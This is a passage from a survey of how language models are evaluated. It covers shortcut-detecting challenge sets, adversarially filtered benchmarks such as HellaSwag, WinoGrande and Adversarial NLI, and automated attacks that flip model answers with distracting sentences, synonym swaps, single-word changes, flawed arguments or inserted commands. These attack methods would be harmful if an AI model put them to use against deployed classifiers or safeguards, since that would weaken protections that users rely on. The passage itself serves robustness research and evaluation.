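Newer tests apply the same design to other shortcuts. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) asked 14 models whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The suspected shortcut is to accept conclusions that sound true. In the invented example "All mammals can fly, and whales are mammals, so whales can fly", the conclusion follows but is unbelievable. Six of the models judged more than 95 percent of the arguments correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6 percent. Its answers matched the believability of the conclusion only 51.7 percent of the time, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. The answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, matched believability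 14.5 percentage points more often than they matched logic. A score of 99.6 percent on this test is better evidence of understanding than the same score on film reviews, because the test distinguishes doing the task from using an obvious shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and the leading models are much more capable.

Contrast-set results are harder to interpret for current models. DROP is a set of questions about paragraphs that often require counting or arithmetic. When Gardner and colleagues edited DROP questions, the F1 of a leading model of the time fell from 79.9 to 54.2. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) reports an F1 of 83.1 for GPT-4o on 1,000 original DROP questions. Scores were notably lower on a smaller sample of the questions that experts had edited for the contrast set, even though these were tested in their original form. If the experts tended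 to choose difficult questions, part of the earlier drop came from that choice rather than the edits. A fair comparison would use the same questions before and after editing.

### Repair by further training

A system may fail on a challenge set because its training data contained few sentences of that kind, just as a person who had never seen a double negative might misread one until they had a little practice. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tested for this by training a model a little further on items from the challenge set, then measuring its accuracy on both the ordinary test and new challenge items. If the model then does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the ordinary score drops, the two datasets conflict in some way.

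All three outcomes occurred on the stress tests. Training ESIM on 100 extra examples, equal to less than 0.03 percent of MultiNLI's training set, reversed more than 90 percent of the drop in its score on items with "and true is true" or "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. It still did well on ordinary items. Extra training hardly helped with spelling errors. On items about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but ESIM's score on ordinary items fell substantially.

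ESIM probably did not learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. In 35 percent of the number items, the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those items were neutral. A program with three rules based on patterns like this one scored above 80 percent. Because the challenge set itself contained shortcuts, a score that recovers after training on its examples does not prove that a model has learned the skill.

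BERT's failure on HANS could also be repaired. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs of the same 30 types to MultiNLI's training data, an increase of about 8 percent, and BERT then scored 100 percent on every part of HANS. DA still got only 26 percent of the pairs on which the word-overlap rule fails right, because it cannot represent word order. BERT's failure therefore came mainly from its training data. Other research had already found that BERT could handle subjects and objects in other tasks, but MultiNLI had rarely required it to use this knowledge.

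To find out whether BERT had learned more than the 30 types, the researchers left six types at a time out of the added pairs and then tested it on those six. The extra training sometimes helped with the omitted types. BERT learned to reject "The senators ran" as a conclusion from a sentence containing "Unless the senators ran" every time, up from half the time. But it also wrongly rejected "The banker ran" as a conclusion from a sentence containing "Because the banker ran" in 97 percent of cases, although it had always got such pairs right before the extra training. If the test had contained only the "unless" pairs, BERT would have had a perfect score.

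Naik and colleagues found that repairs could be just as narrow on the stress tests. They retrained a simple model on its original training data plus a copy of every item with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on test items with that phrase rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent, close to its ordinary score. When the test items contained "green is not red" instead, the retrained model scored 49.0 percent. A person who had learned to ignore the first phrase would hardly be confused by the second.

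A repair is more convincing if the model wasn't trained on examples like those in the challenge set. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained classifiers on MultiNLI items chosen so that each harmful pattern was equally common with every label. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points. Training on HANS-like pairs raised it far more, but Ravuru and Srivastava's gain cannot come from training on HANS's templates.

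The objection therefore affects how we explain a failure more than how we interpret the score. BERT could have learned to handle HANS, but the version that scored 84 percent on MultiNLI had not. Users of a classifier already in service likewise get the model as it is, even if better training might have improved it.

### Can unfamiliar datasets reveal shortcuts?

In principle, an out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut that nobody has named, because a system that relies on quirks of its training data should do worse on data from another source. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* for models that answer a question by picking out words from a text. They used popular models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and several models they trained themselves.

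They ranked the models in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on five other question-answering datasets. The other used five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that stands close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it could solve and those it could not, and measured how much lower a model's accuracy was on the questions it could not solve. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If *C* is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

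$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, as unrelated rankings would on average.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut use (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

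Three of the five unfamiliar datasets were slightly better than the ordinary SQuAD test at identifying which models relied least on shortcuts, and two were far worse. Natural Questions put about 55 percent of the pairs of models in the right order (τ = 0.09), barely better than chance. A developer who picked the top model on Natural Questions or NewsQA could have chosen one that relied 23 percent more on shortcuts than the best choice. The comparison probably favors SQuAD, since the researchers measured shortcut use on the same questions that produced the SQuAD ranking.

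One reason for the poor results is that datasets from different sources can share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same type of model on each dataset in turn and again measured its use of the shortcuts on SQuAD. The average drop in accuracy when a shortcut did not work was 3.2 percent after training on SQuAD, 15.3 percent after TriviaQA and 16.2 percent after SearchQA. A model can learn a shortcut from one dataset and score well by using it on another. But shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training and the best for detecting shortcuts. The study covers only known shortcuts in one kind of task, and its models are much smaller than today's leading ones. Even so, a good score on an unfamiliar dataset is little evidence that a model avoids shortcuts unless someone has checked that they fail there.

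## Test items selected because a model failed them

A challenge set can only expose a weakness that somebody already suspects. Researchers have also built hard tests by selecting items that a model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, researchers run a model on a large pool of candidate items and drop the ones it answers easily. In model-in-the-loop writing, people write items until the model gets one wrong, and other people check that the mistake was the model's.

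### Filtering out what a model finds easy

*SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering. Each question gives a video caption, such as "A woman sits at a piano", and four possible continuations. One is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. Simple models that looked only at writing style were used to filter out wrong continuations they could easily identify. People scored 88 percent and the best systems scored less than 60, but BERT soon reached 86.

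Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG. BERT still scored 74.8 percent when they removed the caption, and 60.4 percent when they also shuffled the words of each continuation. It had mostly learned to tell machine writing from human writing. So they built a new version of the test, using a better model, OpenAI's early GPT, to write the wrong continuations and BERT itself to filter out the ones that were easy to detect.

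HellaSwag started from video captions and how-to articles and used GPT to write many false endings for each. It then split the questions at random, trained BERT on 80 percent of them to recognize the real ending, and tested BERT on the other 20 percent. It kept the questions but replaced the false endings that BERT easily spotted with others from GPT. It repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.

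On the captions, the filter reduced BERT's accuracy to 25.5 percent, about what guessing would give, but it also reduced people's accuracy to 60 percent, because many of the surviving false endings were plausible. Crowd workers replaced the endings that seemed realistic, which raised people's accuracy to 94 percent and BERT's to about 52. On the finished test of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6 percent and BERT 47.3. In one question about sharpening a knife, BERT chose, with very high confidence, the ending in which the man uses the knife to smooth the stone.

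Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, filtered whole questions instead. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, in pairs whose answers differ because of a small change in wording. After other workers had checked them, 53,000 remained. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa and had it convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers on these embeddings, each on a different random set of 10,000 puzzles, and had each one answer the puzzles it had not seen. If *E(e)* is the set of answers that puzzle *e* received and *y* is the correct one, its score is

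$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{|\{p\in E(e):p=y\}|}{|E(e)|}$$

In each pass, the filter looked for puzzles that models had answered correctly at least 75 percent of the time and removed the 500 with the highest rates. It stopped when fewer than 500 qualified, leaving 12,282 puzzles. RoBERTa was trained on about 41,000 puzzles, including those the filter had rejected. It scored 79.1 percent on the test portion, compared with 94.0 percent for people.

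In one rejected pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues call this dataset bias because a system can match the positive word with the object the monkey loved. But a person would probably answer in much the same way. In a pair they kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other. That pair is harder, but the easier one may test understanding too.

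### Writing until the model errs

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write items that a model would mislabel. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as *contradiction*, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The model labelled the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, two other people labelled the pair, and a third settled any disagreement. For a passage about a journalist's assassination, one worker wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him. The passage entails this, but the model answered "neutral".

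After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items, and the workers then tried to write items that this model would fail. The target was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the others. The third round added news, fiction, speech and how-to texts to the passages from Wikipedia. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the numbers of items and attempts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
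|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average number of attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Errors that other people confirmed | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Target model's score on the round's test | 0.0 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa after training on all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, trained and tested without the passage | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

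BERT scored zero because the test consists of items it got wrong. RoBERTa scored above zero only because the workers tried to fool several copies of it, trained from different random starting points, and each attempt went to only one copy. These models scored about 91 to 93 percent on SNLI.

The two rows of errors show that people confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds, which is why the checking matters. The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from wrong labels. For example, if a model is 99 percent accurate and an unrelated 1 percent of the labels are wrong, half the items in a test made from its apparent errors would have wrong labels. Nie and colleagues' checks seem to have removed most of these items, since an expert who reviewed 500 items per round found only 3 or 4 percent ambiguous or debatable.

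The last row suggests a weakness in the dataset. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues conclude that the items were so hard that the best models could do no better than a model that saw only the hypothesis. That is plausible, because RoBERTa did well on ordinary items after training on this data alone. But a model without the passage also scored 9 to 17 points above the 33 percent expected from guessing, so selecting items that a model got wrong had not removed every clue to the answer in how people wrote the hypotheses.

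### Hard for whom?

The difficulty of such a test depends on which model did the selecting. Write *A* for the event that the selecting model gets an item wrong and *M* for the event that some other model does. The other model's error rate on the selected items is

$$P(M\mid A)=\frac{P(M\cap A)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose two models are each 99 percent accurate on a pool of 100,000 correctly labelled items. One model's 1,000 mistakes become the test, so that model scores zero. If the other model gets 500 of these items wrong, it scores 50 percent. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it gets only about ten wrong and scores about 99 percent. All three scores would come from models that are equally accurate in ordinary use.

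Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A new model can get the highest score by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test leaves out the items it would fail. Filtering can also remove whole skills that the task requires if the model used to select items has already mastered them. If that model handles negation well, few items with negation will remain, and the test may not reveal that a later model handles negation badly.

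Some evidence at the time went against this worry. BERT had filtered HellaSwag, yet it still scored higher on it than any other model that Zellers and colleagues tried. ESIM with a newer kind of word representation fell from 59 percent on SWAG to 33 percent on HellaSwag, so filtering with BERT had made the test hard for other models too. However, BERT was also the strongest model available, so we can't tell much from these results about how an equally capable model would score. Another result from the same study gives the worry some support. On how-to questions that nobody had yet checked, BERT scored about 41 percent when it had done the filtering and 63 percent when a smaller version of BERT had.

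In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) filtered the evaluation items of four ordinary datasets with each of 18 models in turn, using a variant of the WinoGrande procedure. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered version. Filtering with stronger models generally led to lower scores for all the models. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45 percent after the strongest model had filtered it.

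However, the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it was tested on a set filtered by its own pretrained version. Some of this change is noise, since when all the scores lie between 35 and 45 percent, a few items can alter the order. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong filters also disproportionately selected items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on rounds 2 and 3 while most other models scored near chance. They had too few datasets of this kind to draw further conclusions.

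People who build such sets accept part of this criticism. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented a website where people write items to fool current models. The site includes a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, for which they targeted two models with different designs so that the items would depend less on the weaknesses of one. For opinion classification, they expected to mix items written to fool a model with sentences from real texts. Their main argument is that a system in a critical role has to cope with the worst inputs people give it, and that an average over ordinary inputs does not measure how well it does so.

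Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different uses of these items. A collection of one model's confirmed failures is good evidence that the model has weaknesses, and Nie and colleagues showed that it is also useful for training a better one. But it is a poor way to rank that model against others. Using several target models does not resolve Bowman and Dahl's concern about coverage, because the items still leave out whatever all the targets can do.

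### How the hard tests became ordinary

Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag by pretraining alone would take a billion hours on a fast graphics processor of the time, unless methods improved. Methods have since improved, and in Deußer and colleagues' tests, Jev scored 95.5 percent and Qwen3.8-27B 94.9, about the same as the people in the original study. HellaSwag is an ordinary test for these models because nobody used their failures to select its questions. It is also old and public, so they may have seen it in training.

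HellaSwag may also be a worse test than it was in 2019. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. Gemini found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1 percent of them, including advice to choose car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". This was partly intended, since the wrong endings were supposed to look absurd to people and convincing to BERT, but many are absurd whatever comes before them. A version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters chose the right ending for about 92 percent of the questions, and for about 70 percent when it saw only the endings. Seeing the beginnings therefore added about 22 points. The rest of the score could come from spotting bad text, which is how BERT had beaten SWAG.

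The same check found more than one correct ending in 8.0 percent of the questions. If each of these questions has two acceptable endings, a perfect reader who had to guess between them would score about 96 percent, so there may be no room left for improvement.

Current models that score alike on HellaSwag can differ widely on WinoGrande. A system called UNICORN had reached 91.2 percent on WinoGrande by 2022, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) did not treat that score as a sign of much progress in common sense. The filter had often removed one puzzle of a pair and left the other, and many of the remaining puzzles did not meet the original rules for such questions. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5 percent for GPT-4 with worked examples and 80.2 percent for the largest Llama 2 model. Jev scores about the same as UNICORN, but Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, which had no worked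 examples, score lower than RoBERTa did in 2019 after training on 41,000 puzzles.

On Adversarial NLI, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B score about 74 percent over all three rounds, compared with 53.7 percent for RoBERTa at launch. Jev still does worse in each successive round, even though the items targeted BERT and RoBERTa rather than Jev. If the items were hard only because of quirks in those two models, Jev's scores should not fall this way. Some of the difficulty must come from the items themselves, whether from the inferences they require, their longer and more varied passages, or labels that remain doubtful.

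### Measuring the time to find a failure

Bowman and Dahl did see a role for adversarial testing as a competition in which people attack several systems and the organizers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. Each system is then tested on items aimed at its own weaknesses, so none gains an advantage by being unlike the model that an earlier team used to select items.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did something close to this with four versions of one classifier in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They were interested in systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, and used stories as a harmless stand-in. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. Only letting such a sentence through counted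 as a failure.

The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on ordinary story excerpts, then added, in three stages, examples that had fooled it. Contractors first wrote such examples unaided, GPT-3 then paraphrased them, and finally contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers removed an ordinary excerpt for each example they added, so all four versions trained on 166,210 examples.

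On an ordinary test of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the first version missed two injuries and so did the last. The two in between missed three and two. All of them achieved this by being very strict, and rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts as well. The time that contractors needed to find a failure, however, had doubled:

| | First version | Last version |
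|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and they do not overlap in either row. The ordinary test could not have revealed a difference of this size. For two misses in 2,447, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 0.02 to 0.30 percent, so one version could be several times as reliable as another without the test showing it. By a standard calculation, a test would need roughly 58,000 injuries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved miss rate. At this test's rate of injuries per excerpt, finding that many would mean labelling more than two million excerpts. Bowman and Dahl make the same point about accurate systems in general, noting that detecting a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many items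 as detecting one from 80 to 81.

Searching is cheaper because people do not look at random. Someone reading ordinary excerpts would have met one miss in about 50,000, while a contractor with the tool produced one in a quarter of an hour. If each attempt takes *t* minutes and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time to the first failure is

$$E[T]=\frac{t}{q}$$

A skilled attacker finds failures much more often than chance would produce them, so a few days of work yield enough for a comparison. Nie and colleagues reported that their workers needed an average of 199 seconds per confirmed error against BERT in the first round and 355 seconds against RoBERTa in the second.

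A weakness of the measure is that *q* depends on the attacker as much as on the classifier. The tool alone cut the time needed to fool the first version by about a third. Ziegler and colleagues addressed this in the main comparison by randomly assigning contractors to a version each day without telling them which. The resulting times can support a claim that one version is harder to fool than another for these people with these tools. They cannot be converted into a failure rate in ordinary use, and they do not show how long a different attacker would need.

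The later failures were also somewhat milder, according to one of the researchers, who rated them without knowing which version they came from. In the most serious of ten sampled failures of the first version, a character says of another's injured hand, "It's your only one!" In the worst from the last version, a woman arrives in the afterlife and sees her father there, which implies only that he had died. But when members of the team used the same tool to attack the classifiers, they found failures that were more blatant than those the contractors had found and involved direct injuries, partly because the team looked in different places.

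## Automatic search for inputs that change the answer

Even with their tool, the contractors at Redwood Research needed 13 minutes on average to find one failure of the weakest classifier. A program can try thousands of edits in that time. It starts from a test item that the system answers correctly and searches for an edit that preserves the label but makes the system answer incorrectly. Each attempt uses one query to the system, and the program stops when it succeeds or reaches its query limit.

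If A(x) is again the set of label-preserving edits of an input x with correct label y, the program tries to solve

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\;\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\quad\text{with at most }B\text{ queries}$$

Here f(x') is the probabilities the system returns, B is the budget, and the loss ℓ measures how far the system is from the correct answer. *JevAdvBench*, a set of adversarial tests for decision models, states the problem in much the same way. For a question with several options, its loss is the highest probability of any wrong option minus the probability of the right one, so a loss above zero means a wrong answer.

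Suppose a system labels the invented review "A warm and funny film, if a little long" as positive with a probability of 0.95. The loss is the probability of "negative" minus the probability of "positive", which is 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90. Replacing "warm" with "cosy" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.80 and raises the loss to −0.60, while replacing "funny" with "amusing" raises the loss only to −0.70. A greedy program keeps "cosy" and tries further edits. Both edits leave the label at "positive", so someone who saw only the label could not tell which edit to keep.

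The program cannot reliably check whether an edit belongs to A(x), because that would require a reader who knows the right answer to the edited text. Instead, it usually follows a rough rule, such as replacing words only with ones that a separate program rates as similar.

### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang avoided much of this difficulty by adding a sentence to the original text instead of changing it. They used SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their program changed some words of the question, made up an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar in up to five versions of each sentence, and others removed any that were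 ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. The program tried the remaining versions on the system and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and a leading system correctly named him as the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence is about a different person, number and event.

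Across sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding an approved sentence chosen at random lowered the average to 46.6, so most of the drop did not depend on the search. When the program could instead add any ten words, including gibberish, and use the systems' probabilities to choose them, the average for the four systems tested this way fell to 6.7.

People also did worse on the searched sentences, with an F1 of 79.5 instead of 92.6. But the program kept the worst result out of as many as five, which gave people more chances to make a mistake. When the sentence was chosen at random, people scored 89.2. The four systems that Jia and Liang examined most closely answered with a phrase from the added sentence in 96.6 percent of their failures, compared with 27.3 percent for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of one system's failures and found only one in which the added sentence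 could pass as an answer to the question.

These results are good evidence that the systems relied heavily on matching words. A system that had followed the paragraph would not have given an answer about the Champ Bowl, because the question was not about it. The system that named Jeff Dean also did better when a question repeated the paragraph's wording. Among the questions it still got right, 41.5 percent shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0 percent of those it got wrong.

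Retraining helped only against the same attack. Jia and Liang trained one system on paragraphs that ended with an added sentence containing a false answer, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, only slightly better than a system without the extra training, which scored 34.3. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers.

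### One word at a time

Most later programs edit the text itself. A group led from MIT noticed that many of the successful edits changed only one word, and that the same words kept appearing. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made classifiers label business news as technology news. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, therefore measured how much a single word can do. They took the texts that a classifier labelled correctly and, for each word *w* in its vocabulary *V*, calculated the share κ(*w*) of texts whose label changes when *w* replaces one of the existing words. Their measure of robustness is

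$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

For a BERT classifier of film reviews, ρ was 83.8 percent, so an average word could change the label of 16.2 percent of the reviews. Among the most powerful 0.1 percent of the vocabulary, about 30 words, the share was as high as 49.4 percent. Chandler (2025) writes in the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* that a tenth of a percent of the words account for almost half of all reversals, but the 49.4 percent is a share of the reviews, not of all reversals. Even if each of the 30 words changed the label of half the reviews, together they would produce only about 0.3 percent of all the reversals that the 30,000 words can cause.

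The measure also includes word replacements that change the meaning of the text. Replacing "dull" with "superb" in a one-line review should change its label, so even a perfect classifier would have a ρ below 100 percent.

In the attack itself, Xu and colleagues tried to preserve meaning. Their program tried 50 powerful words in every position and counted only edits that another model rated as close to the original sentence. It changed BERT's label on 93.5 percent of the film reviews and 82.7 percent of the news stories that BERT had labelled correctly. Human annotators judged that 93 percent of the edited reviews and 87 percent of the edited stories kept their original label. If those samples were representative, about 87 percent of the reviews (0.935 × 0.93) had a one-word edit that changed BERT's label without changing the correct one.

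BERT is an old model, but the experiment also shows that an ordinary test is a poor measure of this weakness. After BERT was trained further on one-word edits, the program's success rate dropped from 82.7 to 33.7 percent on news and from 93.5 to 61.8 percent on film reviews. Accuracy on unedited text changed by less than a point, from 93.7 to 94.3 percent on news and from 87.7 to 87.5 percent on film reviews.

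### When the edit changes the right answer

TextFooler, a widely used program of this kind, replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. In one film review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct because the new words made the review negative.

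Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of the text. On sentences from film reviews, the average rating was 3.37, not far above "not sure". They then required replacement words and edited sentences to be much closer to the originals, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to 4.18, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent.

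Most of that drop came from requiring the words to be similar. Without that requirement, the success rate was 52.9 percent, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6 percent. In some of the remaining failures, BERT was clearly wrong. It correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used methods often choose replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because lists of synonyms mix different senses of a word. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimated that 96 to 99 percent of successful synonym attacks do not preserve meaning. People had rated the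 replacements one at a time, so the paper estimated the chance that a whole sentence was valid by raising the share of acceptable replacements to the power of the number of replacements. If 40 percent were acceptable, for instance, a sentence with three replacements would have a 6.4 percent chance of being valid (0.4³). This assumes that several changes in one sentence do more damage than each does alone, which is plausible, but the ratings did not measure it.

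These findings seem to conflict with the 93 percent that Xu and colleagues report, but their annotators answered an easier question, which was whether an edit kept the correct label. Changing "funny" to "exciting" changes what a review says about the film but not its correct label. The same annotators found that 69 percent of TextFooler's edits to film reviews kept the label. A classification test depends only on the label, so a rule that edits must preserve the full meaning also excludes some edits that expose real mistakes.

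### Searching for Jev's mistakes

*JevAdvBench* applies the search to Jev, the decision model that scores high on most ordinary tests of short English texts. Its 862 questions cover tasks such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. For most of its twelve kinds of edit, a language model receives the question, the correct answer and the results of earlier attempts, and proposes up to 24 new edits at a time. The query limit ranges from 64 to 1,024.

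Jev does not always give the same answer to the same request, so some apparent successes could be due to chance. To measure how often chance errors occur, the researchers sent unaltered questions again, and 4 of 2,388 answers were wrong, or 0.17 percent. If errors were independent, a program that sent one unaltered question 100 times looking for a wrong answer would find one about 15 percent of the time. The researchers therefore sent each final edit three more times after the search and counted a success only if at least two of the answers were wrong. Chance alone would produce that result less than once in 100,000 questions.

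By this standard, the edits flipped 46.3 percent of Jev's correct answers. The rate varied greatly by kind of edit. The last column of the table gives the median number of queries in successful searches.

| Edit | Correct answers flipped (percent) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Options in a different order | 2.4 | 24 |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0 | 18 |
| Synonyms | 9.1 | 109 |
| Changes to characters within words | 24.1 | 578 |
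| Somebody's opinion about the answer | 57.5 | 24 |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4 | 24 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2 | 24 |

The overall rate also counts edits that insert commands into the text, so it depends on the mix of methods as well as on Jev.

One question concerned a message to a bank: "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" Jev was asked to choose what a complete answer must provide, and it correctly chose a limit over a balance, a location or a refund. Paraphrases and synonyms did not change its answer. The researchers then appended an argument that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the direct answer must be the balance. Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

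This failure resembles the one that Jia and Liang found. Jev mostly handles different wording but often fails to ignore added text that should not affect the answer. This failure is weaker evidence about understanding than theirs, because *JevAdvBench* has no human score for comparison, and some of these bad arguments might mislead people too.

The researchers measured how much the search itself contributed by comparing it with a single proposal on 465 combinations of a question and a kind of edit. A single proposal flipped 13.1 percent of the answers, and the full search flipped 43.2 percent. Attacks that ended within the first 24 queries accounted for 29.0 percent. Searching raised the success rate most for rewording, where a single proposal succeeded only 0.8 percent of the time. Someone who paraphrased each item only once could easily conclude that Jev is robust to rewording, when a longer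 search would have found failures.

Jev's clean accuracy of 92.9 percent on this test is not very informative, because 586 of the 862 reference answers are ones that Jev itself gave consistently in ten runs. Three AI agents, working without seeing Jev's answers, agreed with 584 of the 591 labels that originally came from Jev. The researchers reviewed the other seven and corrected five. If Jev repeated its own answers on all 586 questions, it got about 215 of the other 276 right, or 78 percent.

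This problem affects the flip rate less, because the rate only covers questions that Jev first got right. A flip would be wrongly counted if Jev and all three agents had made the same mistake and the edit corrected it, which is probably rare. The choice of labels may make Jev look more robust than it is, because questions that it answers the same way ten times are likely to be harder to flip.

### High confidence in wrong answers

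On ordinary questions, a user can avoid many mistakes by accepting only confident answers. *JevAdvBench* tested this with a confidence threshold of 0.8, using questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. When the researchers resent these questions unaltered, 99.4 percent of the answers passed the threshold, and none of those was wrong. After the attacks, 58.7 percent passed, and 23.5 percent of those were wrong. So 13.8 percent of the attacked requests produced a wrong answer that no person would have reviewed. When the attacks used flawed arguments, 81.6 percent of the answers that passed were wrong.

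A threshold of 0.99 reduced the error rate among the answers that passed to 7.9 percent, but only 37.7 percent of answers passed. Good calibration on ordinary inputs gives little protection here, because the search uses Jev's probabilities to pick inputs that Jev gets wrong by a clear margin.

### What happens to 50 film reviews

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a range of published methods to edit 1,332 test items from 16 sources and see whether Jev's answers changed. The items included 50 film review sentences from SST-2, which is among the simplest tests Jev was given. To check the edits, two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each edited item without seeing the reference answer. An edit passed only if both models still gave the reference answer. At least one edit made Jev answer wrongly on 69.7 percent of the items it had originally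 got right, or 36.6 percent when only edits that passed the check were counted.

Jev correctly labelled 49 of the 50 film reviews when it had to choose between "positive" and "negative". The attacks flipped 46 of these answers, or 93.9 percent, and 36 of them, or 73.5 percent, with an edit that passed the check. Jev was therefore still right on 13 of the 50 reviews:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\frac{49-36}{50}=26\text{ percent}$$

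With so few reviews, the Wilson interval for accuracy under attack is wide, from 16 to 40 percent. The interval for clean accuracy, which was 98 percent, runs from 90 to 99.6 percent, so the drop is far too large to be sampling error. If a system with 99 percent clean accuracy lost the same share of its correct answers, its accuracy under attack would also be about 26 percent.

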